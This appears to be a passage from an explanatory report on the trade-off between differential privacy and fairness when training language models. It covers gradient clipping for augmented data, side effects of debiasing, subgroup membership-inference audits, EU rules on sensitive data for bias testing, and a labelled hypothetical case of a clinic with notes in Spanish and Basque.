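The pair then adds at most C to the sum, as a single sentence would, and ε stays at 3. If the two gradients were clipped separately, they could add as much as 2C to the sum. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) introduced this averaging for altered copies of images and notes that it does not increase the privacy loss. The averaging requires computing two gradients per record.

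Clipping the average gradient is safe only if the average covers only one record and its copies. *DP-Mix* (2023) explains that if a developer averages several people's gradients and then clips the result, adding or removing one person can reverse the direction of the clipped average, a change of up to 2C. If a record consists of all of one person's data, the average should cover all of that person's sentences in the batch and their copies.

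Averaging also removes the distortion in the earlier nurse example. If p is the probability of "she", the average push is (1 − 2p)/2 whichever pronoun came first, so p settles at 50% for any clipping limit.

To reduce computation, a developer can choose either the original or the copy at random each time the record is drawn. This also keeps the guarantee, but in the image experiments, using one altered version at a time reduced accuracy. A developer who can't change the training code can instead treat the original and the copy as separate records and train at ε = 1.5, which keeps ε for the pair to at most 3 but requires more noise.

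### Side effects of debiasing

Changing the data to help one group can affect others. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) edited English Wikipedia in three ways. They removed sentences that stereotyped a chosen group, removed every sentence that mentioned the group, or swapped references to paired groups. They then trained TinyBERT (14 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million) on the edited text, without DP, and tested both models for stereotypes about six groups.

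The stereotype score for the chosen group usually moved toward 50, but scores for other groups often moved away from it, and the pattern was hard to predict. Training TinyBERT from scratch without sentences that stereotyped men increased its stereotyping of women. Swapping male and female references reduced GPT-2's stereotyping of all six groups in one setting, but increased a TinyBERT version's stereotyping of White people.

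Zheng and colleagues also continued training Llama 2 7B on text without any sentences that mentioned women.

| StereoSet stereotype score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.7 | 66.3 |
| Men | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Black people | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| White people | 67.7 | 65.1 |
| Christians | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Muslims | 59.5 | 55.5 |

The two increases are only 1.3 points each, and every result in the study comes from a single random seed. Retraining alone can change scores for individual categories by more than that, so some of these side effects are probably due to chance. Zheng and colleagues therefore make claims about the direction of the changes, not their significance. They also didn't compare their results with a Llama model trained on unedited Wikipedia, so some of the changes may come from the extra training.

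The results may not carry over to CDA, because the swapping method replaces the original sentences, whereas CDA keeps them and adds copies. The results are still a reason for a developer who balances "he" and "she" to test for racial and religious bias too. Removing every mention of a group may also make the model worse at writing about that group, which StereoSet can't detect.

### Which groups and harms to test

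Testing only the smallest groups isn't enough, because size alone doesn't determine how much DP worsens a model's performance for a group. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* compares private image generators with a non-private baseline for each group. Developers of small language models can do the same by comparing each group's next-word loss or task accuracy with and without DP. The groups should include people whose dialect is rare in the pretraining text, even if they are common among the users.

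The harms to test for depend on what the model does. A keyboard model mainly needs tests of how well it predicts words in each dialect. A model that writes letters or summaries also needs tests of its own output for stereotypes, because scores on prepared sentences are a poor guide to the stereotypes in the text it writes.

Unequal exposure to attacks is also a harm. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) attacked synthetic text made by three methods at several privacy budgets. They compared randomly chosen records with unusual ones, such as outliers and records with rare labels.

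Without DP, the unusual records were hardly easier to detect than the random ones. DP made both kinds harder to detect but protected the random ones more, so the unusual records were more exposed at every privacy budget. Attackers could still identify up to about 18% of the unusual records while wrongly flagging 5% of nonmembers. A tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage.

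This is consistent with the guarantee, which only caps leakage. A developer could not remove the risky records in advance, because no feature of a record predicted its exposure and the most exposed records changed from one release to the next. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend auditing each release.

### Sensitive data for fairness tests

To compare how a model performs for different groups, a developer has to know who belongs to each group, and privacy law restricts that information. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal a person's race, religion or health, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A company that collects as little personal data as possible may therefore be unable to tell whether its privately trained model performs poorly for a minority group.

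The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) addressed this conflict when it was adopted in 2024. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its main conditions were:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, can't serve the purpose.
- The provider secures the data, strictly controls access and doesn't pass the data to others.
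- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an EU amendment to the Act took effect on July 27 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. In its original proposal of November 2025, the European Commission also wanted to replace Article 10(5) with a broader exception that could cover other AI systems and models. Developers should check the consolidated Act before relying on either version of the exception.

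Developers can publish the results of a fairness test with little privacy risk to the people whose texts were used. Suppose a developer tests a model on one text from each of 200 members of a minority and wants to publish its accuracy with ε = 1. One person can change the number of correct answers by at most 1, so the usual (Laplace) noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 answers, or 0.7 percentage points. That is smaller than the ordinary sampling error, which is 2.8 points at 80% accuracy. But adding noise to the published figure doesn't remove the need to collect and hold the group labels.

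Volunteers can supply the labels with explicit consent, although the people with the most to fear from disclosure may be the least likely to volunteer. Some useful comparisons don't need these labels. For instance, developers can usually tell what language a text is in by looking at the text itself, though the language can hint at a person's ethnic origin.

### Principles for choosing

Measurements can show what each budget costs each group, but not which cost is acceptable. Developers could settle that in several ways.

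Developers could treat privacy as a fixed limit, setting ε according to the harm a leak could do and then making the model as fair as possible within it. This suits text that people shared in confidence, since developers can improve an inaccurate model later but can't take back a leaked diagnosis. But choosing the limit is still a judgment, because no mathematical rule makes ε = 4 acceptable and ε = 8 unacceptable. Treating the limit as fixed can hide a decision to let the smallest group lose the most accuracy to protect everyone's privacy.

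Developers can also set a minimum level of performance for the worst-served group and choose the strictest privacy budget that meets it. This rules out models that perform well on average but fail a minority. Ramesh and colleagues similarly write that synthetic data isn't a viable way to preserve privacy if it introduces unfairness. However, meeting the minimum may require a looser privacy budget, and the people it is meant to help may also be the most exposed to attacks.

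Developers could instead publish the options and decide together with the people affected, who may not value privacy and accuracy as an engineer would. A patient with a stigmatized illness could reasonably want more privacy, while one who struggles to be understood could want more accuracy. But a decision about one model applies to everyone who uses it or whose data trains it. A majority can outvote the group that the decision harms most, and those who take part can give away the privacy of those who don't.

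### An invented case: clinic notes in two languages

A hypothetical clinic has two notes for each of its 18,000 Spanish-speaking and 2,000 Basque-speaking patients. It wants to tune a 1-billion-parameter model to suggest a diagnosis code for each new note. Both of a patient's notes count as one record. The table gives invented accuracies and the largest share of patients in the training data that an attack could correctly flag as being there if it also wrongly flags 1% of people who are not (ignoring δ).

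| | Spanish notes | Basque notes | Gap | Limit on attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned on the notes | 62% | 50% | 12 points | – |
| ε = 1 | 74% | 55% | 19 points | 2.7% |
| ε = 4 | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 55% |
| ε = 8 | 82% | 76% | 6 points | over 99.9% |

If the clinic sets a fixed privacy limit of ε = 4, it chooses the model with ε = 4. It then tries to help Basque speakers without raising ε, perhaps by first training the model on public medical text in Basque. With a limit of ε = 1, it would have to accept the widest gap in the table or find other ways to narrow it.

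Requiring at least 75% accuracy in each language leads to ε = 8, while requiring at least 65% leads to ε = 4. The higher minimum would also be hard to verify. If the model gets 76% of the Basque test notes right, the clinic needs about 4,900 independent test notes to be 95% confident that the model's true accuracy is above 75%, but it has only 4,000 Basque notes in total.

If patients choose ε, the outcome depends on the rule they use. Raising ε from 4 to 8 gains Spanish speakers 2 points and Basque speakers 8, while weakening the privacy guarantee equally for both. With one vote per patient, the Spanish speakers could easily outvote the Basque speakers and set ε = 4 for everyone. If each language group had to agree, the clinic might need a compromise.

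As a compromise, developers could give each group its own privacy budget. The clinic could tune the model on the Spanish notes with ε = 4 and then on the Basque notes with ε = 8. As long as no patient has notes in both languages, each group's guarantee depends only on its own stage. Basque speakers would get better predictions but a weaker guarantee, which is fairer only if they chose it. The second stage could also make the model worse at Spanish.

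The clinic must also count the privacy loss from comparing the models. If it trains all three models on the same patients and picks one after seeing the results, simple addition gives a total ε of 13, even if it releases only the model with ε = 1. It could avoid this by using public or synthetic notes to choose the budget.

### When not to release

If the clinic requires both ε ≤ 4 and at least 75% accuracy in each language, none of the three models qualifies. The clinic could collect more Basque notes, since more data reduces the effect of the noise, or keep staff in charge of coding while it looks for a better method. Releasing the model for Spanish notes only would protect Basque speakers from bad suggestions but leave them without a tool that benefits other patients.

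Poor results for one group can be a reason not to use that group's data, even when the average result is good. At ε = 1, tuning improves accuracy by 12 points for Spanish notes but only 5 for Basque. If a test on more notes showed no gain for Basque, the clinic would have no good reason to train on the Basque notes.

Ramesh and colleagues add that generating synthetic text may be unethical or harmful in some settings, even when the text scores well. A clinic might decide this about notes on abuse, for example, if patients expected only their doctor to use them. The clinic should decide before publishing a model or dataset, because it can't recall copies that others have made.
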